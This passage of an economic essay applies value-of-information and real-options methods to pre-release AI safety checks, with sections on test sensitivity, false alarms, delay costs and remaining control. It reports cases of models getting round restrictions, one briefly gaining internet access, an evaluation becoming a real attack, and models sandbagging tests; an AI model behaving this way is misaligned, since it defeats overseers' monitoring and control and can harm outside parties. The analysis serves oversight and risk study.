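A developer can also make a check more valuable by having more control when the result arrives. Suppose it restricts what its staff can do with the new model and protects the weights better, raising remaining control before public release from 0.60 to 0.85. The check at that stage then prevents 36.1 of harm instead of 25.5, and its net value rises from 15.8 to 26.4.

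Making the check perfect, with control still at 0.60, would add only 9.25. In this example, a developer with a fixed budget should therefore pay up to 10.6 for the extra control before spending the same amount on a perfect check. The extra control also moves the best stage for a single check from before internal use to before public release.

The contrast is sharper after release, when a flawless test would add 2.3 but raising remaining control from 0.15 to 0.25 would add 4.75. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it, so it gets more from the monitoring it already does. This supports Winter and Bullock's case for government help with the security of model weights, although the value of any measure depends on how much control it preserves.

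### When the developer bears only part of the loss

The calculation so far includes everyone's losses and benefits. Suppose instead that the developer receives the whole benefit of 100 but would bear only 100 of the 1,000 loss, with other people bearing the rest.

If the best check, the one before internal use, raises an alarm, the chance that the system is dangerous is then 44.1%. By stopping, the developer would save itself an expected 37.5 but give up an expected 55.9, so it would go ahead. Because the alarm cannot change that decision, the check is worth nothing to the developer, even though it is worth 23.1 to society. The other four checks cannot change the developer's decision either, so they are also worth nothing to it.

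Tests would have to be much better to solve this problem. With these figures, the developer would have to bear about 15% of the loss before it acted on the alarm, and about 27% before it would pay for the check. Alternatively, a law could require it to stop.

The result also depends on who gets the benefits. If users received four-fifths of them, a developer that bore a tenth of the loss would give up only 11.2 by stopping, and would heed the alarm. A gap between the developer's share of the benefits and its share of the losses distorts the decision. The gap is very wide for a company that expects to capture a large part of a new market and expects that a catastrophe would bankrupt it long before it could pay for the damage.

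### Ranking warning signs: the conditional-trees study

Researchers have also used value of information to find which future events would be most informative about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, did this between 2022 and 2023, and *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports the results.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks, along with three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term predictions. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. Each then named events, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change that probability. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the estimated risk at the end of every branch.

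The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one, and a smaller set of questions went into a longer survey, with about 20 minutes for each. Eleven experts who were worried about AI also took the survey, though each saw only three or six of the questions. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, and the experts at 16.8%.

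For each question, the researchers measured how far a person expected the answer to move their estimate of the risk. An event that would change someone's mind completely scores low if that person thinks it will almost certainly not happen. Scores are percentages of the maximum, which would be a question that settled the matter. Some of the main results were:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
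|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does little to reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems keep many people from their money, votes, movement, internet, housing or work by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
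| By 2070, AI investment is high, but experts find safety very difficult and politicians neglect it | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently safe in its aims by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The study used the superforecasters' ratings to compare its questions with popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Its questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Its questions about events between 2050 and 2070 were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

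The rankings within the table are much less reliable. No difference between individual questions was significant, and some scores depend on one person's answers. The clearest case is the second row, where one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven thought the event more likely and on average would hardly have changed their estimates. The filter was also weak. Among the questions about 2030, the researchers had picked the experts' second-ranked question at random from the bottom half of the list.

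The experts found questions about 2050 to 2070 far more informative than questions about 2030, with average scores of 5.9% and 0.63% (p = 0.043), while the superforecasters saw little difference. So at least for people worried about AI, the most informative evidence seems to come late, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict.

But the study's "value of information" measures how much a belief would change, without accounting for what anyone could do in response, so it differs from the quantity in the formulas above. In the running example, the study's measure ranks the check after release above the check before internal use, at 71% and 37% of the maximum. Ranking them by net value reverses the order, at 4.2 and 23.1 respectively.

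The study's measure also mixes what an event reveals with how people would react to it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts thought extinction more likely after a warning event, when such an event might frighten governments into action. The institute replied by pointing to the small sample and the particular event in the question. It added that a similar group in a separate project expected the risk to fall after warning events that killed many people, mostly because of how people would react. Anyone who wants to use such an event as a check has to specify that reaction in advance, including who would stop what.

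Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to public forecasting, which should eventually provide larger samples. More forecasts would make the rankings more reliable, but they would not make the events useful as checks, because the superforecasters' highest-scoring warning sign occurs only after a million people have died.

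## Estimating test accuracy, the cost of delay and remaining control

To apply the net-value formula to a real project, a developer needs evidence for the check's sensitivity (s), false-alarm rate (f) and cost (c), and for the remaining control (a). The running example uses exact, invented figures, but a real developer would have a range for each, sometimes a very wide one. Sensitivity is among the hardest to estimate, because it depends on the danger the developer is trying to discover.

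### How graded tests detect danger

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a set of tests ranked by the severity of the danger each one detects. For computer attacks, an easy test might ask an AI to find a known flaw in a small program, and a hard one might ask it to break into a well-defended network. In the model, an AI always fails tests above its true level of danger. It may also fail a test below that level, perhaps because the test is badly designed. Testers report the highest level at which any test reveals danger, which is a lower bound on the AI's true level.

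Suppose the developer will stop the project if the result reaches a certain threshold, and the AI's true level is above it. Every test between the threshold and the true level is then a chance to raise the alarm. We can divide that stretch of the scale into many thin slices, each of width du. A slice at level u raises the alarm with a probability of about r(u)·du, where r is the detection rate per unit of danger. The alarm fails only if every slice misses, and multiplying all those chances of a miss gives an exponential. The probability of detection is therefore:

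**1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from the threshold to the true level**

If r is constant, the integral is just r multiplied by the distance past the threshold. For an AI that is 0.5 units past it, a rate of 2 gives a 63% chance of detection and a rate of 0.5 gives 22%. Other distances give very different answers:

| Distance past the threshold | Detection at r = 2 | Detection at r = 0.5 |
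|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 22% |
| 1 | 86% | 39% |
| 2 | 98% | 63% |

So the same tests can have a sensitivity of 18% or 98%, depending on how dangerous the AI is. To get a single figure for s, a developer has to average over the levels of danger it considers plausible. If a dangerous AI were equally likely to be 0.1, 0.5 or 2 units past the threshold, s would be about 60% at the higher rate and 30% at the lower one.

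That average probably undervalues the check slightly. The dangerous AIs that the check misses are mostly just over the threshold and would tend to do less damage, so the ones it detects make up a larger share of the expected harm than of the dangerous AIs.

### Bias, lag and missed crossings

Bova and colleagues also examine what happens as successive AIs become more dangerous. In their illustration, danger is measured from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit each period. They compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. The delays they report are consistent with detection rates of 2 and 0.5.

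If the rate is constant, the testers' estimate soon falls below the true level of danger by about 1/r on average, which is half a unit for the better tests and two units for the worse ones. A developer that measures a danger of 4 with the worse tests should therefore suspect that the true level is nearer 6, which is past the threshold.

The second problem is lag, the time between an AI crossing the threshold and the tests showing it:

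| Tests | Average lag, better tests | Crossings missed, better tests | Average lag, worse tests | Crossings missed, worse tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at every level | 0.5 periods | Almost none | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Rate falls to 0.1 above level 6 | Just under 0.5 | About 10% | 1.27 | About 40% |
| As above, with the threshold set beyond the fall | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% |

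The average lag for the worse tests falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27 in the second row only because it excludes undetected crossings, and many of the slow detections have become misses. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had caught past problems could likewise mistake worse tests for better ones.

Testing only well beyond the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. When Bova and colleagues swap the rates, so that the tests are poor up to level 6 and good above it, the lag grows by about one period and the estimate is far too low when the AI reaches the threshold. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and harder ones. They also recommend starting early, because a developer that starts late has less time to reach the same detection rate and knows less about how fast danger is rising.

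Competition makes this harder. In one of their simulations, developers spend enough for good tests at first, then cut spending as the rewards for speed grow. The estimate becomes more accurate until, just past the threshold, the AIs become too capable for the tests and the error jumps. Past accuracy in measuring danger is therefore weak evidence that the tests will work on the next, more capable AI.

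The model is most useful for comparing ways of spending a testing budget, because r is hard to estimate for a real test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports the percentage of responses in which an AI schemed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, reports the percentage of tasks an AI completes. Neither percentage is a detection rate. If an AI succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts, ten independent attempts would reveal the ability 97% of the time. If the AI never succeeds, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out.

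### What limits real tests

The accuracy of a test depends partly on how much access testers have to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of access. Black-box access lets testers send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including the ability to train it further. Testers who can use only the public version are worse off than those with any of these kinds of access, because its safeguards may hide what the model can do and usage limits may allow too few runs for a reliable result.

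Outside testers also usually get only days to work. Apollo Research and AISI, the UK government's AI testing institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, they could design tests for the particular model, repeat them and fix faulty ones. Charnock and colleagues expect wider access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, which would improve both s and f. Wider access also raises c, since the developer's staff must supervise the testers and protect company secrets, and the release may have to wait.

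They suggest that the fullest access might suit cases where a decision to deploy depends on the result. By definition, this is true of every check before release. A developer could measure how much extra access helps by giving two teams the same models, some with known dangerous abilities, and letting only one team examine the models' internals.

A new kind of model can also make old tests obsolete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not caught. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way round. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access.

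OpenAI tested the new monitoring by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged what it missed to be of low severity. Replays like these are probably the most realistic way to measure sensitivity, but they overestimate it, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and a monitor is likely to do worse on those that nobody noticed.

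A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bova and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research in which models strategically underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a check would catch 75% of dangerous models if none of them recognised it, but that 30% of the models it would have caught do recognise it and hide the behaviour. The check's sensitivity then falls to about 53%. Its false-alarm rate stays the same, because safe models have no dangerous behaviour to hide. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe.

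To estimate the 30% in this example, a developer needs to know how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The rate of recognition alone is not enough, because a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. Comparing test results with records of ordinary use would give some indication, but only once people are using the model.

### Capabilities that are getting harder to measure

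METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures ability, not danger, but it has had unusually careful scrutiny, so its error margins suggest how accurately anyone can measure a frontier model.

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, which narrowed the margins of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

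The improvement did not last. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks and had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Bova and colleagues' model would predict this when an AI nears the limit of what the available tests can measure.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that capabilities were becoming harder to measure. At that pace, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress. A developer with a threshold inside the interval could not tell whether the model had already crossed it or would cross it in the following year.

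It is also uncertain how far results on tasks with checkable answers apply to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Dangerous abilities that depend on judgement, such as planning a long deception, may therefore lag behind coding, and a threshold set in hours of coding could trigger too early for them.

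The trend in METR's time horizons is much more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress at the current pace. This is a problem for checks because their thresholds depend on the level of the time horizon. The trend is more useful for estimating the cost of delay.

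Outsiders may also lack the evidence they need to estimate a test's accuracy. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping other developers. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator that read only the published version could not estimate s or f and would have to trust METR's judgement of accuracy.

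### Counting false alarms

Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise a false alarm, so their model cannot be used to estimate the false-alarm rate f. That rate has to be measured by running the check on safe systems. The assumption keeps the mathematics manageable, and they suggest relaxing it in future work.

Suppose a developer tries a check on 20 models with a dangerous ability and 20 without it. The check catches 15 of the first group and wrongly flags one of the second. These results give s = 0.75 and f = 0.05, the same values as for the check before internal use in the running example. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval is 0.51 to 0.91 for s and 0.001 to 0.25 for f.

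The uncertainty about f matters more. If s were 51%, the net value of that check would fall from 23.1 to 12.9, but if f were 25%, it would fall to about 4. If both were true, the check would not be worth running. Most projects in the example are safe, so a small error in f affects many more cases than the same error in s.

Even if a check wrongly flags none of 60 safe models, the developer can be only about 95% confident that f is below 5%. Few developers have 60 suitable models, and several versions of one model aren't independent cases. The developer also has to decide which models count as safe. Older models that many people have used for years without serious harm are reasonable candidates, but a check may perform differently on them than on a new model.

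False alarms are easier to count when a check runs continuously. OpenAI's monitoring can pause a long task and ask the user to review it, and the user can let it continue if the alarm was false. Dividing the number of false alarms by the number of harmless tasks gives f. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since reduced unnecessary interruptions. The records are less useful for estimating s, because nobody reviews tasks that raised no alarm.

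### Pricing a delay

A developer can estimate from past tests what a check will cost in staff and computing power. The rest of the cost comes from delay, through idle hardware, lost revenue, postponed public benefits and a lost lead over rivals.

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026, giving a rare view of the costs of delay. In July, one of its safety evaluations turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the highest danger level for computer attacks in the company's own framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement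 learning run was still on hold.

The second halt came after an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and resumed on October 1, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. KSL dates the incident to September 2, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates it to September 20. The later date seems more likely because TechSpot refers to OpenAI's own incident report. If the halt began on the day of the incident, it lasted 29 days by KSL's date or 11 days by TechSpot's.

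**Idle hardware.** A developer can measure how many chips stand idle and for how long. The loss is the value of the work those chips would have done, minus the value of any other work they do instead. In an invented example, leaving 100,000 chips idle for two weeks at $2 per chip per hour costs $67 million. If four-fifths of them could switch to equally useful work, the loss would be $13 million. OpenAI continued with smaller training runs and evaluations during its first halt, so much of its hardware was probably busy.

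The published figures cover other costs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for the computing cost of investigating the July attack. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That cost lasts as long as the monitoring and grows with use, so a developer should not treat it as a one-off fee.

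**Lost revenue.** A developer that pauses training can still sell its existing models, so it loses the extra revenue that the new model would have earned, minus the cost of serving the extra customers. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. If all that growth depended on new models and continued at the same pace, a two-week delay would lower revenue by about $150 million a quarter until the company caught up. The actual loss might be much smaller, since Sam Altman said that the pause would affect later releases, while OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon.

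**Postponed public benefits.** During a delay, people who would have used the new model have to use an older one, and they lose the difference in value between the two. This loss is the hardest component to measure, and it could be the largest if the new model would speed up medical research. Nick Bostrom's model of pausing measures the loss from slower medical progress in lives. Postponed benefits also overlap with lost revenue, because users pay the developer part of what they gain, so an analyst who counts the full value to users should not add the revenue again.

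**Lost lead.** A lost lead can be measured in capability doublings. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month delay covers about 0.8 of a doubling, and a rival that kept going would end up with a time horizon about 1.8 times as long. At the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months, the same delay would have covered only 0.4 of a doubling. A two-week delay covers about 0.13 of a doubling at the current pace. Because the trend is fairly robust, this is one of the better-measured parts of c, though it is harder to express in money. Losing the lead to a rival harms the developer, but it harms the public only if the rival is less careful or less useful, and rivals might also slow down.

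Only the cost of waiting for a result belongs in c. OpenAI spent much of the time in both halts repairing its systems after a problem had appeared, and the cost of pausing after an alarm should be counted as part of the response to it. These halts suggest that a false alarm can delay a developer by weeks without making it lose the model.

Rough estimates of c may be enough. In the running example, the check before internal use would remain worthwhile until its cost rose from 4 to 27.

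### Estimating remaining control

Remaining control, a, is easier to estimate as the product of three parts: the share of harm that has not yet happened, the chance that nobody outside the company has a copy of the model, and the chance that an order to stop would work in time. With invented values of 90%, 95% and 90%, a is 0.77. Multiplying the parts assumes that they are independent and that one stolen copy would make stopping useless. If a thief could do only part of the damage, a would be higher.

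| What lowers remaining control | What a developer can measure | What it has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The number of users, the systems the model can reach, and recorded incidents | Harm that nobody has noticed |
| Copied or published weights | Downloads from the official source | Thefts, and copies made from other copies |
| Dependent customers | How many rely on the model, and how long they need to switch | Whether the company would cut them off |
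| Sunk spending | The amount, from the company's accounts | How far it makes managers reluctant to stop |

Internal use can do harm outside the company. KSL reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation, so even a check can reduce the control it is meant to protect.

Withdrawing something also doesn't take it back from people who have already seen it. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model got round its restrictions and posted a new training method to a public contest. The company soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in record-setting entries of their own. Nobody was hurt, and the spread was probably useful in this case, but a dangerous method could spread the same way.

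Developers have the least control over weights they have published. The number of downloads is only a minimum for the number of copies, because anyone can pass one on, and the exact total hardly matters if a few capable attackers are among the recipients. For unpublished weights, the developer needs to estimate the probability of theft. Security tests can inform this estimate, though mostly by finding unknown weaknesses. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL. After such findings, a developer should lower its estimate of its control, at least until it fixes the flaws.

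A company has less remaining control when customers depend on its model, because their dependence slows the decision to shut it down. If a hospital needs two months to replace a model, the company may leave it running until then, and if it does, it cannot prevent the harm done in the meantime. Contracts and usage records can show how many customers would need this kind of delay. They also show where a shutdown would itself do harm, which makes a false alarm worse.

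Sunk spending works differently. It raises what the developer gives up by stopping, but does not change how much harm stopping would prevent. Suppose a model will bring benefits of 160 and costs 60 to train. Cancelling before training gives up a net gain of 100. After training, the 60 is spent either way, so cancelling gives up 160. A careful calculation would therefore use a larger B at later stages, though the running example does not.

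Managers may also continue because they have already spent so much. Investors add to the pressure. Liu reports that OpenAI's operating loss reached $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and that some shareholders were disappointed, and asks whether a company in that position would delay for risks it cannot fully quantify. A developer's record of acting on past alarms is better evidence of whether it would delay than its stated policy.

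The speed of a shutdown is easier to measure. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. That could allow an hour of further activity, about as long as its long-running model took to find a way past its restrictions. The shutdown switch can also fail, as TechSpot reports it did in the September incident. A developer can rehearse a shutdown on an ordinary working day, time it and use the result in its estimate of *a*.

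## Deciding whether to wait with real-options methods

Real-options analysis can estimate what a developer gains by waiting before it releases a finished model. The method grew out of disputes over projects that would destroy natural areas. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they care only about average outcomes. Arrow and Fisher made the same argument that year about developing wild land.

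### A two-period example

The argument also applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In this invented example, releasing the model now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it brings another 60 if the model is safe, which has a probability of 0.7, or a loss of 100 if it is dangerous. A developer that waits can still release the model at the start of the second period, but misses the first-period benefit of 10.

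| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 | 22 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 | 12 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.7 × 60 | 42 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours releasing now, because 22 is more than 0. A developer that considers waiting but doesn't account for what it will learn also releases now, because 22 is more than 12. Waiting is best only if the developer expects to learn something and would act on it.

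If the developer can learn about the danger by waiting, then waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above 10%, the point at which the expected loss from an irreversible release equals the 10 that waiting gives up. A developer that ignores learning would release at any chance of danger below about 44%, so between 10% and 44% it would release a model it should hold back.

The net-value formula for checks gives the same answer. A perfect test with an instant result would be worth 27, because it would prevent a net loss of 90 with probability 0.3. Waiting a period for the result loses 10 in the 70% of cases where the model is safe, or 7 on average. That leaves 20, which is also the difference between 42 and 22. Real-options analysis and value-of-information analysis agree here because both count the avoided harm as a benefit and the delay as a loss.

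Waiting is worth less when the information it provides is imperfect. If the developer uses the wait to run a check with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, waiting is worth 32.4, which is 10.4 more than releasing now. At that false-alarm rate, the check has to detect at least 40% of dangerous models for waiting to be better than releasing now.

### What quasi-option value measures

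Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a formula for quasi-option value, the gain from being able to learn before committing (they call it simply option value). Let R be the return from releasing in the second period, which is either 60 or −100. Since holding back earns nothing in this example, the formula becomes:

**Quasi-option value = E[max(0, R)] − max(0, E[R])**

In this example, waiting is worth 42 if the developer learns from it and 12 if it doesn't, so quasi-option value is 30. But a developer that waits and learns instead of releasing now gains only 20, because releasing now is worth 22. Quasi-option value is higher because it measures the gain over waiting without learning, which no sensible developer here would choose.

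Economists have confused the two quantities before. In 2000 Anthony Fisher, Arrow's co-author, argued that quasi-option value was equivalent to the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's standard book on investment, which measures the full gain from being able to wait. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof. They split the full gain into the value of new information and a "pure postponement value", which is what waiting would be worth if nobody learned anything, minus what acting now is worth. In the example, postponement alone changes the outcome from 22 to 12, so:

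**Full gain from waiting = quasi-option value + pure postponement value = 30 − 10 = 20**

*Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?* (Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, 2004) shows that the two measures can still coincide if the decision-maker would hold back even without learning. If the chance of danger in the example were 50%, releasing now would lose 10 on average, so a developer that expected to learn nothing would never release. The developer's expected value would be 0 without learning and 30 with it, and both measures would be 30.

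The distinction matters because a large quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the correct rule, which is to act now only if the net present value of acting exceeds quasi-option value plus the "simple option value", the value of being able to act later without having learned anything. In the original example, releasing now is worth 22 and waiting is worth 30 + 12 = 42, so the developer should wait. If the first-period benefit were 35 instead of 10, quasi-option value would still be 30 and waiting would still be worth 42, but releasing now would be worth 47, so the developer should release.

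Analysts also define quasi-option value in different ways. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the best immediate choice, which would be 20 here. Anyone reading a quasi-option value for a delay therefore needs to know what the analyst compared the delay with. Adding the 30 to a calculation that already includes learning would count the same benefit twice.

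Fisher and Hanemann use the partly hypothetical example of a wild relative of maize that researchers discovered in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant grows back every year and resists several diseases, so breeders might use it to produce cheaper maize. Fisher and Hanemann set the expected future benefit of developing the land where it grows at $3.111 billion and that of preserving the land at only $0.763 billion. The option value was still $0.328 billion, so development should have started at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

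There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value supported more conservation but affected the decision much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the value of being able to learn more before committing was over 75% of what respondents would pay. I expect the Costa Rican result to be the better guide for AI, because analysts disagree widely about the chance and size of a catastrophe.

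### Losing or keeping control

The two-period example assumes that nobody else can release the model while the developer waits, and that the developer can do nothing about the model after releasing it.

Suppose instead that there is a probability q that someone else releases the model during the wait, perhaps by stealing the weights. The world then suffers the full harm if the model is dangerous, an expected loss of 30, and the developer's project brings none of its benefit. Waiting is worth:

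**(1 − q) × 42 − q × 30 = 42 − 72q**

This exceeds the 22 from releasing now only if q is below about 0.28. If the chance of such a release were 3% a month, q would pass that level in the eleventh month, so a developer with these figures could not justify waiting a year unless it protected the weights better. Cutting q from 0.2 to 0.1 would be worth 7.2. With the imperfect check described earlier, waiting would be better than releasing now only if q were below about 0.17.

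The limit also depends on whose benefits count. If the other party's release would serve users just as well, a government that cares about users, not who supplies them, would value waiting at 42 − 30q and prefer to wait if q was below two-thirds. The developer and the government could therefore disagree about the delay even if they agreed on every probability. The calculation treats q as fixed, although the other party's plans may depend on what the developer does.

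Now suppose that nobody else can release the model, and that the developer runs it on its own computers and can withdraw it. If the truth becomes known in the second period whether or not the model is in use, releasing now is worth 22 + 30a, where a is the remaining control, or the share of the harm that withdrawing the model in the second period would still prevent. Releasing now and waiting are worth the same when a is two-thirds. A developer that could still prevent 80% of the harm should therefore release now, while one that could prevent only half should wait.

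Aslaksen and Synnestvedt, drawing on Hanemann, express this as the difference between two values of information. Learning is worth 30 to a developer that has waited and 30a to one that has released, so waiting has an informational advantage of only 30(1 − a). The standard result, in which learning is worth nothing after the commitment, is the case where a = 0.

### Waiting for a value that keeps changing

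In the two-period example the truth arrives all at once. Many investments have a value that moves a little every day, as the value of an oil field moves with the price of oil. For these, Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book, *Investment under Uncertainty*, gives a threshold. Let V be the value of the completed project and I its sunk cost. The investor should wait until V reaches V*, where:

**V\*/I = β/(β − 1)**

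**β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ²)**

Here r is the interest rate. The payout rate, δ, is the yearly income the investor gives up by waiting, as a share of V. The volatility, σ, measures how much V typically moves in a year.

The derivation has three steps:

1. While the investor waits, the option has some value F(V). After an adjustment for risk, its expected growth has to match the interest rate, which gives the equation ½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0.
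2. A solution has the form F = A·V^β, where A is a constant. Substituting it produces the quadratic ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0, and β is its positive root.
3. At the threshold, the option is worth exactly what investing would bring, so F = V* − I, and the two values also rise at the same rate, so F′ = 1. Together these conditions give β = V*/(V* − I), which rearranges to the formula.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would set the threshold at 1, since any project worth more than its cost would go ahead. With an interest rate of 4%, the formula gives:

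| Payout rate | Volatility | β | Threshold, V*/I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 4% | 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 40% | 6.82 | 1.2 |

At a volatility of 20%, the project has to be worth twice its cost, and at 40% nearly four times. But as the last row shows, these multiples are this high only if waiting forgoes little income. A frontier model may well have a very high payout rate, because newer models overtake it within months and the income lost in those months can't be recovered. A developer that considered only its own profits would then have little reason to wait, however volatile its market.

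### Why market volatility says little about catastrophe

To use the threshold for a release, an analyst would have to include harm to other people in the irreversible cost and then estimate σ. Share prices are a poor source for this estimate, although they are the obvious one because analysts can measure their volatility every day.

A share price reflects only what shareholders can lose. Suppose a company is worth 100 and its model could cause 1,000 in damage. The shares cannot fall below zero, so at least nine-tenths of the damage never affects the price. Share prices also move with interest rates, demand and the success of rivals. A threshold based on share-price volatility would therefore be higher for a harmless chatbot in a turbulent market than for a dangerous model from a company with stable earnings.

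Past price records are also unlikely to include the event in question. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that a ten-year price record contains none. In that case, the volatility measured from the record would be the same as if the danger did not exist.

The mathematics also assumes that the value moves smoothly, so an investor can watch it approach a threshold and respond. A catastrophe may come without warning. In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) criticize the usual models on similar grounds when analyzing investment in AI with human-level general ability. In their model, a developer's potential profit jumps up after a breakthrough and down after a failure or a public backlash, at unpredictable times and by unpredictable amounts. The developer keeps paying for research and repeatedly decides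 whether to launch, continue or give up. Gries and Naudé conclude that the size and frequency of the jumps determine how much time and money to invest, and that the necessary investment may be too large for most private firms.

Jumps describe catastrophe better than a random walk does, but Gries and Naudé apply them to profit, so harm to outsiders would lower the project's value only through lost sales or stricter regulation. A model of precaution would need a separate estimate of the harm itself, which can't be obtained from market prices.

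### Where the learning comes from

Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something, so it matters where the learning comes from. In Fisher and Hanemann's model, what people learn does not depend on whether they develop the land. They defend this assumption for wild species by arguing that researchers discover a plant's uses by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. The assumption is much weaker for AI because much of the evidence comes from use, as Collingridge argued about technology in general.

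Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, distinguishes three ways for a company to learn. It may learn just by waiting, as with next year's oil price. It may learn from other companies' experience, which also encourages waiting, though if every company waits for the others, nobody invests or learns. Or it may learn only by investing, which is a reason to start early.

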